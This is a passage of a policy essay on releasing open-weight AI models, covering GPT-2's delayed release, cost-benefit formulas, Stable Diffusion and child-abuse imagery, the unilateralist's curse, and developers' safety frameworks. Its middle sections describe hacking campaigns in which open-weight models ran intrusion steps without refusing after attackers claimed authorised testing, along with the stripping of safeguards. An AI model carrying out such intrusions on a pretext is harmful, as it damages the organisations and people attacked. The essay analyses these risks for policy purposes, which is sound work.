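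A plan to sell GPT-2 is the least likely explanation for the delay, since OpenAI released the model for free less than four months after Microsoft invested. The headlines may have helped OpenAI find investors, but the order of events doesn't prove that it sought the headlines for that purpose.

I find Lipton's suggestion that both sides were partly right the most convincing. OpenAI's staff probably did worry about misuse, and the company presented that worry in a way that attracted a lot of attention. Two people credited on the announcement, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic and have remained cautious about open weights. They held that view before they had a closed model to sell, though OpenAI's leaders were already thinking about commercial income.

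### Restraint that costs little

OpenAI gave up very little by withholding GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy, one of its founding researchers, has estimated that the computing to train it cost about $43,000. The company had no paying customers for the model and no large competitor for such customers. It lost some goodwill among academics and, if Sutskever was right about recruitment, some of its appeal to new staff. The publicity made up for at least part of that loss, and the February announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. A company that cared only about its own interests might have made the same decision.

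GPT-3 is a better test, because by then the weights had commercial value. In May 2019 OpenAI had listed other people's ability to train similar models among its reasons for releasing a larger GPT-2. The same reasoning would have favoured publishing GPT-3 by July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 and anyone could download a model at least as good as the original GPT-3. But OpenAI kept the weights private even after it stopped selling the original GPT-3 in January 2024, when it no longer had income from that model to protect. Danger to the public is a poor explanation for this, as it is with Anthropic's first Claude models. OpenAI released no new weights for a large language model until gpt-oss in 2025.

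The GPT-2 episode therefore shows that a developer can delay a release, let outsiders study the model and publish it once secrecy no longer helps. It doesn't show that the developer will publish a model when secrecy is profitable, or withhold a dangerous one when release is profitable. Solaiman and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in November 2019, when they warned that "conflicts of interest related to model sharing should be avoided in commercial contexts". Ten months later, OpenAI gave Microsoft, its largest investor, an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

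## Which harms and benefits of a release fall on others?

Withholding GPT-3's weights was good for OpenAI, but whether it was good for everyone else depends on harms and benefits that didn't affect OpenAI's finances. A student who gets free tutoring from an open-weight model receives an external benefit, and a hospital that criminals attack with the same model suffers an external harm. A developer that considers only its own interests ignores both, so it may release a model that it should have withheld, or withhold one that it should have released.

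### Two rules for the same decision

Call the developer's private gain from a release G, the benefit to everyone else B, and the total harm H. The developer bears some share of the harm, s, for example when customers leave after a scandal. If it considers only itself, it releases the model when:

G > sH

Society as a whole gains from the release when:

G + B > H

Each term measures the difference between releasing the model and keeping it closed. H is therefore the marginal harm, and G is negative if the developer would earn more by selling access.

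The table works through two examples. The figures are invented, in millions of dollars, and the developer bears 5% of the harm in both.

| | A release that does more harm than good | A withheld model that would have done good |
|---|---|---|
| Private gain (G) | 200 | −50 |
| External benefit (B) | 500 | 500 |
| Total harm (H) | 900 | 100 |
| Harm the developer bears (sH) | 45 | 5 |
| Developer's net result from release | 155 | −55 |
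| What the developer does | Releases | Withholds |
| Society's net result from release | −200 | 350 |

Society's net result minus the developer's is B − (1 − s)H, the external benefit minus the external harm. When these are about equal, a selfish developer makes the same choice as an impartial one. A selfish developer is too ready to release when the external harm is much larger, and too reluctant when the external benefit is much larger. Making the developer pay for all the harm, for instance through liability law, would prevent the harmful release in the table but would not bring about the useful one, because the developer would still receive none of the external benefit.

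In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) describes the developer's payoff in almost the same way, as profit minus the share of harm the developer bears. Commey expects developers to withhold too much when restricted access is more profitable and to release too much when wide adoption is.

### What users save and researchers gain

One estimate of the benefit to others uses prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many competing models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) summarises the study, which covered May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the traffic and cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens. Open models cost $0.23 and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. The study estimated that moving work to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year worldwide.

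Most of that $25 billion is money that users could save but haven't. They keep paying for closed models, partly because switching takes effort and partly because they value reliability. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) lists computing, engineering, maintenance and checking the model's work among the costs of using open weights, but a price per token covers only the computing.

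A user's saving is also partly somebody else's loss. Suppose a firm pays a closed developer $100 for work that costs $40 to run, then switches to a company that hosts an open model at the same running cost and charges $45. The firm saves $55 and the host earns $5, but the closed developer loses $60 in profit, so society gains nothing overall. Society does gain when the lower price makes new work worthwhile, such as a task worth $70 that nobody would have paid $100 for. The $25 billion is therefore a poor estimate of B. It also describes open models in general rather than the effect of publishing one more.

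I know of no direct estimate of what open weights are worth to research. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the weights' economic value and used comparisons instead. One is a European Commission figure of €65–95 billion a year for the EU. They attribute it to open science, but the Commission's study was about open-source software and hardware. Software is also an imperfect guide because programmers can read and correct source code but not the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights.

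Another way to estimate what users gain from a release is to ask what a replacement would cost. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) calculated in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of chip time, or about $6 million at the rental prices of early 2024. A university that downloads the weights avoids that bill. But most universities would have gone without the model rather than pay $6 million, so the replacement cost overstates what they gain.

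It is hard to put a monetary value on the research that released weights make possible. Kapoor and colleagues note that scientists need weights to study how a model works internally, and that they can't repeat an experiment after a company retires the closed model they used. Some studies, such as one that simulated how people behave online, including when they are abusive, also need a model without safety filters. Researchers who want to trace a model's biases to their origin need the training data as well as the weights.

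### Stable Diffusion and images of child abuse

Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The accompanying software included a filter for sexual images, but users could disable it with a small change to the code. They could also fine-tune the model on photographs of a particular person. In October the company raised $101 million at a valuation of about $1 billion.

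The following June, the child-protection charity Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that people were using such models to make realistic sexual images of children. These images made up less than 1% of the abuse material in the online communities Thorn examined, but they had become more common since Stable Diffusion's release.

In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery and gets it removed, reported 20,254 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that nearly 3,000 broke British law. Offenders could download everything they needed, then make images offline, where nobody could detect them.

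That December, David Thiel of the Stanford group reported that LAION-5B, the public collection of image links from which Stable Diffusion's training data was drawn, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of abuse. He recommended that websites stop distributing models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safeguards. Runway, which had published version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people's copies stayed online.

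Some of this harm would occur without open models. Kapoor and colleagues note that people had long made fake sexual images with Photoshop, and that one automated Telegram account had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women before Stable Diffusion existed. But open models made it much easier for people without technical skill to depict a specific person, and some run on a phone. The developer of a closed model can block such requests. Kapoor and colleagues therefore judged the added risk of sexual images made without consent to be "considerable", and warned that AI-generated images of child abuse could overwhelm the police.

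The harm fell on the children depicted and on investigators who had to work out whether a picture showed a real child who needed rescue, while Stability AI received $101 million from investors. The release also gave many artists and small businesses a free image generator, and nobody has found a convincing way to weigh that benefit against the abuse. But Stability AI had another option besides releasing this model or releasing nothing. It could have filtered sexual images out of the training data before the first release, as it did for the next version, released that November.

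### Cyberattacks that open-weight models helped to run

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. By late 2026, security companies had documented hacking campaigns in which attackers used Chinese open-weight models for much of the work.

*Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a harm that fell on others. The attackers used Cairn, a program that lets a model choose a step in an intrusion, carry it out, record the result and choose the next. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), they ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and gained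 access or took data at 10. At an American teachers' union, they reached the records of more than a million members.

Thirteen of the operations ran on GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and the rest on two versions of DeepSeek V4. The attackers claimed the work was authorised security testing, and neither developer's models refused, so the attackers didn't need to remove the safeguards. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of targets rather than the sophistication of the attacks, which relied on familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords. It thinks one person or a small team was responsible.

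A larger campaign began on 17 October. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the security company CrowdStrike found that a group with links to China had targeted more than 200 organisations in under two weeks, with confirmed activity inside nine of them. The group mainly used DeepSeek, and a person directed the work.

It is unclear how much of this harm publishing the weights caused. Neither account establishes whether the attackers downloaded the models or paid for an online service. If they used DeepSeek's own service, they could have done the same even if DeepSeek had never published the weights. The October group's software can also connect to closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though those companies could have noticed the activity and closed the accounts.

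Attackers who can get past a closed model's safeguards don't have to wait for an open one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on a set of hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, rated the model's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Price may matter more than ability. Commey cites AISI's estimate that a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Opus at advertised prices, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

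Defenders benefit from low prices too, and Commey's model helps to show which side gains more from a release. Suppose the model is closed, and some group would find an adequate substitute at a steady rate of λ per year, by stealing weights, for instance, or by waiting for a competitor's release. If the model would add q to the group's abilities, publishing it gives the group, on average, an extra

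q × e^(−λt)

after t years. The exponential factor is the probability that the group would still have been without a substitute.

With Commey's illustrative rates, well-equipped attackers would find a substitute for a released model after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after about 1.43. One year after the release, it still adds 39% of the model's usefulness for those attackers and 50% for the defenders. Casual attackers, who have no other way to get such a model, gain nearly 100%. Commey assumes that well-equipped attackers can remove safeguards, but that safeguards still deter some casual users.

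Whether the defenders' gain is worth it therefore depends heavily on how many casual attackers there are. The largest models may attract few, because running and modifying them takes skill and expensive equipment. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. Because of these barriers, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats misuse of the largest models as a risk mainly from well-resourced groups. But anyone can rent access from a hosting company, although the host may notice abuse that the developer can't.

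The clearest case of a defender benefiting from a release is still Hugging Face, which used GLM 5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the July attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls that overstated. One incident can't show how often defenders need open weights, and a closed developer could give approved defenders a version with fewer restrictions.

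### Why rare disasters are the hardest harm to estimate

A biological attack could kill far more people than any cyberattack so far. The available tests measure a model's knowledge of biology, which is only part of what an attacker would need. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI found that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory problems, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. CAISI has since found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models.

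Turning such scores into expected deaths requires guessing how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay from mid-2025, does this for models that can give amateurs significant help with biological weapons. It estimates that publishing such models, rather than keeping them closed behind good safeguards, would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year on average, mostly from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid, which killed around 30 million people.

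The essay puts the added chance of a pandemic at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". Exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so 100,000 would require a chance of about 1 in 300, or some pandemics worse than Covid. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year amount to a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That is at least four times the estimated $25 billion that users could save, even if every dollar saved were a gain to society. If the chance were a tenth as large, the harm would be $10 billion to $100 billion, which could be less or more than the savings.

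Ten years without such a pandemic would be weak evidence about which figure is right. The probability of getting through ten years without one is 97% if the annual chance is 1 in 300, and 99.7% if it is 1 in 3,000. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely would be only about 51% sure of the lower one after those ten years. A developer could publish dangerous models for a decade, see nothing go wrong and reasonably believe it had been careful.

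Past averages are a poorer guide to future pandemics than to most other harms because a few pandemics cause most of the deaths. An average over a period without a severe one is therefore far too low. The number of attackers could also change suddenly. The essay raises the possibility that one widely reported attack would inspire others, as mass shootings seem to. Researchers also cannot run the decisive experiment, because it would involve helping people to make a weapon.

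Despite its estimate, the essay concludes that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm. Its author puts the chance that AI systems escape human control at about 30%, and thinks open weights would reduce that danger by helping safety researchers and making the public more aware of AI. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and preferred small ones, which become dangerous later than large ones do. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing only small models. The author replied that some researchers did use fairly large models, but agreed that the benefit was uncertain.

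The conclusion therefore depends on weighing one speculative danger against another. The essay calls publishing such a model "a unilateral and aggressive action for an AI company" unless a third party without a conflict of interest made the decision.

### Is the evidence of marginal risk strong?

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for showing that open models add to a risk:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out.
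2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences work.
4. Provide evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six were incomplete. Research on biological risk, for example, had shown that open models can provide accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but the same information was already on the internet. They saw a considerable risk from sexual imagery and a low one from automated searches for software flaws. For the other kinds of misuse, they thought the evidence mostly didn't settle how large the risk was.

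This was a judgment about the studies, and Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study may still be right. They also acknowledged that their method omits dangers nobody has thought of yet and doesn't weigh risks against benefits.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) starts from the fact that nobody can undo a release. It argues that the risks of releasing some highly capable models may outweigh the benefits, in which case developers shouldn't release their weights, at least initially.

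Much of this disagreement is about whether critics should have to show that a model adds to the risk, or developers should have to show that it doesn't. If the burden is on critics, developers can publish almost anything new, because the best evidence of misuse appears only after release. But developers who must prove a model adds no risk may never publish a strong one, because nobody can rule out every misuse. I think developers should have to prove more as the possible harm grows, since waiting for evidence of misuse is far more dangerous when the harm could be a pandemic than when it is spam.

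The estimated harm of a release depends just as much on the baseline. OpenAI got its reassuring result for gpt-oss by comparing it with existing models, while the essay on biological weapons uses a hypothetical world with no open models of that ability as its baseline. Both results could be correct for the same model. Closed models aren't perfectly safe either. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, although those companies can fix these weaknesses.

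More recent publications have strengthened the case that misuse happens, but they haven't settled how much of it open weights add. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that people had fine-tuned numerous open models specifically for harmful tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, so the main concern is highly motivated attackers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that open weights increase the risk of terrorism and large cyberattacks. Wang went on to run the Meta division that published Muse Spark Open. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls the added risk compared with closed models unclear.

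Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 was close to a natural experiment. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would delay the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). More than a month after the weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Claude Mythos, then its strongest hacking model, in April.

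Within weeks, companies disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He described how the research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it with Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, and many of the disclosures may have come from defenders looking for flaws to fix. The episode suggests that open models can do real damage, but it is not yet clear how much damage withholding them would have prevented.

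Misuse of open models is also less likely to be recorded. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" partly because it could see what its users were doing. A developer would have no record of someone using a downloaded model in the same way. A short list of known incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one.

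In Commey's calculations, the best release policy depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured, including how quickly attackers find substitutes and how many people attack only because a model is public. He compared four policies: keeping the model closed, giving it to selected defenders before everyone else, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with hardly any. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% and keeping the model closed in 18%. The figure for keeping the model closed fell to 8% when he narrowed the ranges of assumptions and rose to 32% when he widened them. Because the percentages depend on ranges Commey chose himself, they aren't probabilities. A developer that makes its own estimates also has to choose these ranges.

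## What happens when many developers each decide alone?

Two careful developers can make different assumptions about the same kind of model, so one may conclude that it is safe to publish while the other doesn't. If both have built it, the one who thinks it is safe decides for both, because the other can't take back weights that are already public. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

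### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgment of whether it would do good. The most optimistic person then decides for all of them. In 1859, for instance, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

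The publication of how the hydrogen bomb works is a closer parallel to publishing weights. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism, and all kept it secret. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, then worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to tell whether the magazine's staff were wrong.

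Auctions have a similar problem, the "winner's curse". The bidders' average estimate of an item's value may be accurate, but the winner is usually someone who guessed too high.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, everyone wants to do good and is as likely to underestimate the value of acting as to overestimate it. The group still acts too often, because one member's overestimate is enough for the action to happen. Removing every developer's conflict of interest would therefore not remove the unilateralist's curse.

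### Ten developers and one dangerous model

Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that ten developers have built one like it. Each has a 10% chance, p, of wrongly judging it safe to release. Each developer therefore holds back with a probability of 1 − p, or 90%. If their errors are independent, the probability that all n developers hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one releases the model is:

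1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release, the chance that at least one does is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). If self-interest doubles each developer's chance of error to 20%, the chance of a release rises to about 89%.

| Developers able to release | Each has a 10% chance of error | Each has a 20% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
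| 3 | 27% | 49% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% |
| 20 | 88% | 99% |

A fairly small bias can double a developer's chance of error. If the errors follow a bell curve, as in Bostrom and colleagues' examples, an optimistic bias of 0.44 standard deviations raises that chance from 10% to 20%. A single badly biased developer also makes a release much more likely. If nine developers each have a 10% chance of error and the tenth has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one releases its weights is 81%.

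The curse affects only releases that do more harm than good. If publishing the model would be beneficial and each of the ten developers has a 50% chance of recognising this, the chance that at least one publishes is 99.9%.

### Shared mistakes and unequal abilities

Real developers' errors aren't independent. They use many of the same tests and read the same research, so they will sometimes make the same mistake. Suppose a standard test misses the danger 5% of the time, and all ten developers get it wrong when that happens. Suppose each developer also makes enough mistakes of its own to bring its total chance of error to 10%. The chance of a release is then about 45% instead of 65%. If all ten always made the same mistakes, it would be only 10%, the same as for one developer.

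The drawback of shared mistakes is that nobody can give a warning when the same test misleads every developer. If developers err independently, most of them will see the danger and can warn the one that doesn't. A shared commercial interest makes every developer more likely to err without making their errors coincide, so it raises the chance that at least one of them releases its weights.

The formula also covers only the developers that can build the model. If each has a 10% chance of error, the chance of a release is 27% with three developers and rises to 65% once seven more catch up. The leaders' restraint therefore delays a release more reliably than it prevents one, as happened with GPT-2.

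The developers that can release a model may also be unusually optimistic about releasing it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to take an action because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. A researcher who thinks open weights are dangerous, for example, is unlikely to found a company that publishes them. The companies that can publish weights could therefore be more willing to do so than the average opinion of AI researchers would suggest.

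### A baseline that moves with every release

One mistaken release also changes how other developers assess their own models. The released model becomes part of the baseline against which they measure marginal risk, as earlier models did for gpt-oss.

Suppose the best open model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of dangerous abilities, and every developer is willing to publish a model that scores up to 5 points higher than the best one already open. After six releases, the best open model could score 70. No developer would have published a 70-point model at the start, yet none has broken its rule. Each developer measures only the risk added since the previous release, and no company has to answer for the total increase.

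The baseline can also jump if one developer wrongly publishes a 70-point model straight away. Everyone else with a similar model can then correctly say that theirs adds almost no risk. Withholding the next model couldn't bring the risk down again, but better defences could, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

A fixed baseline avoids this problem because competitors' later releases don't change it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for judging whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for help with new biological and chemical weapons.

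But a fixed baseline is less useful for deciding what to do, because it can make a model look dangerous even when withholding it would change nothing. OpenAI classifies a model against the 2021 baseline, but it reintroduces a moving baseline when it judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient, because it then considers the risk from other companies' models.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk that competitors' models already pose. Publishing estimates of both the absolute and the added risk would at least let outsiders see the total.

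### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Some developers' safety frameworks let them relax their precautions in response to a competitor's actions. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. For "Critical" models, it also requires safeguards during development. If another company develops or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area".

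OpenAI put this more briefly in its announcement: if a competitor "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this sentence.

OpenAI set conditions on using the clause. It must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to prove it.

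The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor should prevent two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other. It offers less protection when the competitor has published its weights, because users can remove that model's safeguards, and almost any precaution then meets the requirement. The condition about overall risk is also easier to meet once the baseline includes the competitor's model.

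Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. On 1 September OpenAI was still using the framework to classify its Astra model, and its *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 announcement, so the clause apparently still applied.

Anthropic originally made a firmer promise. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers two situations in which the company would delay a model powerful enough to automate AI research:

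- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

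Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, retains both promises and adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It also requires the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, to approve a risk report if an argument about marginal risk played a major role in the decision to go ahead.

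Anthropic gave a public-spirited reason for the change. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic would also lose sales by pausing, and it judges for itself whether it still has a lead.

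Anthropic's policy mainly concerns closed models, while OpenAI's explicitly covers the release of weights. Rules like these can make the curse worse in both cases, because a developer that relaxes its precautions whenever another does has partly let the other decide for it. If all ten developers in the earlier example had such a rule, the 65% chance that at least one makes a mistake would also be the chance that the others have grounds to relax.

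### How much does one more release change?

Defenders of open weights can reply that withholding a model is pointless if an equivalent is already public. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that there was little evidence that open models materially added to existing catastrophic risk. It adds that others can also prevent harm, such as banks that block suspicious payments and companies that control the ingredients of weapons. It argues for restricting powerful open models only when the risk is unacceptable and nobody else can reduce it more cheaply.

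The reply is correct if an equivalent model really exists. But a new model can be cheaper, easier to modify or slightly better than the one it supposedly matches. The essay also relied on the claim that the best models of August 2025 gave criminals "only negligible advantages". The hacking campaigns that used open-weight models a year later cast some doubt on that.

The reply is weaker when the equivalent doesn't exist yet and a developer only expects someone else to publish it. In the example with ten developers, one developer's restraint prevents the release if the other nine also hold back. The chance of that is 0.9^9, or 39%. If self-interest raises each developer's chance of error to 20%, that 39% falls to 13%. "Someone will do it anyway" is probably true in both cases, but even a 13% chance of preventing a catastrophe could justify giving up a lot of revenue. The belief can also be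 self-fulfilling, because if all ten developers reason this way, they will all publish.

### Competition from Chinese developers

In the United States, the argument about competitors is often about China. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. If American companies stop publishing theirs, the argument goes, users everywhere will build on Chinese models, so the danger will remain and China will gain the commercial benefits and the influence over technical standards.

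If American developers held back their weights, DeepSeek probably wouldn't change its plans, since Liang has pledged not to hold back its stronger models. But not every Chinese developer publishes regardless of risk, as Z.ai showed when it delayed GLM-5.3.

The argument is strongest for an American model about as capable as the Chinese ones already available, because publishing it adds little danger and gives users an alternative. The argument is much weaker for a more capable model. If an American developer had published one of the closed models that GLM-5.2 later matched at hacking, attackers would have had that ability about four months sooner. The release could also have helped the Chinese developers it was meant to compete with, because they could have learned from the weights.

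A release reaches other countries too. One reader of *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* suggested that North Korea probably can't build a leading model from scratch but might be able to fine-tune one for harmful purposes.

Each side's releases can also encourage the other's. AI Frontiers attributes the revival of American interest in open models to Chinese releases such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. If companies in each country treat the other country's latest model as the baseline, they can keep publishing stronger models while accurately saying that each one adds little to what is already available.

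### When any one actor can block a good release

The curse also works in reverse, when any one actor can block something the others support. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to free the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays. Similarly, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution that the other four support.

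The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If ten bodies must all approve a beneficial release and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is 65%. This is a good reason not to give many regulators or companies a veto over the release of weights.

Developers rarely have such a veto over each other today. If one withholds a useful model, another can publish something similar, and the first can change its mind later. The exception is a developer so far ahead that nobody else can replace what it withholds. Even then, the loss lasts only until others catch up, though people who needed the model in the meantime are still worse off.

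### Three remedies and their limits

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation who want to serve the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They suggest three ways to do this.

The first is to share evidence and discuss it. This could correct simple mistakes, but people may still disagree afterwards. Some evidence is also dangerous to share. A developer that explained exactly how its model helps make a virus would spread some of the knowledge it was worried about. Competing companies also have commercial reasons to keep their test results secret.

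The second remedy is for each developer to allow for the curse in its own judgment. A developer's decision to release matters only if all the others hold back, so it should ask what it would believe if it knew they all thought the release was a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a developer's estimate of the release's value should be before it publishes, assuming that estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate should exceed 0 if there is only one developer, 0.54 if there are two, and 1 if there are four.

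When four developers each decide whether to release a harmful model with a true value of −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance of a release from about 50% to 9%. If the release is beneficial, with a true value of 1, the chance that at least one developer publishes falls only from nearly 100% to 94%. But to calculate the threshold, developers must know roughly how many others could publish and how large their own errors are. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this calculation in practice. A developer with a conflict of interest would also have to correct for a bias it may not notice.

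The third remedy is to let a group or an institution decide, even if some members still disagree. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the risks. They kept to the pause until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

A majority vote greatly reduces the risk of a mistaken release if developers' errors are independent. If ten developers each have a 20% chance of wrongly favouring a release, the chance that at least six do is about 0.6%, compared with the 89% chance that at least one does. But if a flawed test misleads everyone 5% of the time, the majority will be wrong at least that often.

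It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among developers would leave out most of the people a release affects. Developers that sell closed models could vote against releasing a free competitor, and those that profit from openness could vote for a dangerous release. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether someone who intends to ignore the result should have a vote.

Another objection is that people who act alone have often done good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may simply be more memorable than failures, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the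 curse. Ellsberg risked prison, whereas a company that publishes weights faces much less pressure to conform and may make money from the decision.

The principle also applies only to people acting for the common good, so it gives a company publishing for profit no reason to hold back. A law could bind such a company, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that national laws may recreate the problem between countries, because the most permissive country can allow what the others forbid. In September 2026 OpenAI called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, and wanted the discussions to cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Such standards would reduce the danger only if the countries most willing to allow releases also adopted them.

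## Can a developer's own risk assessment be believed?

When a developer alone decides whether to publish a model's weights, most of the evidence about the danger comes from its own tests. Outsiders can test the model once they have the weights, but by then nobody can withdraw it. Lying about the results would be risky, because anyone with the weights might expose the lie. A more likely problem is that an assessment involves many choices that reasonable people would make differently, and the developer makes nearly all of them.

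### How accurate results can mislead

The table lists the main choices and shows how each can make a release look safer without a false statement.

| What the developer chooses | A choice that reassures | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to assess | Only attacks that could kill many people or do huge damage | Commoner harms, such as fraud and sexual images |
| Which tests to run | Counting how often the model refuses harmful requests | What the model can do once someone removes the refusals |
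| How hard to try | A few attempts with basic software | Abilities that a patient attacker would find |
| Which baseline to use | The strongest open model available | The total danger that a series of releases has built up |
| Where to set the threshold | The model must match experts on every test | A model that helps beginners a lot but falls short of experts |
| What to publish | A statement that the model passed | How narrowly it passed, and on which tests |

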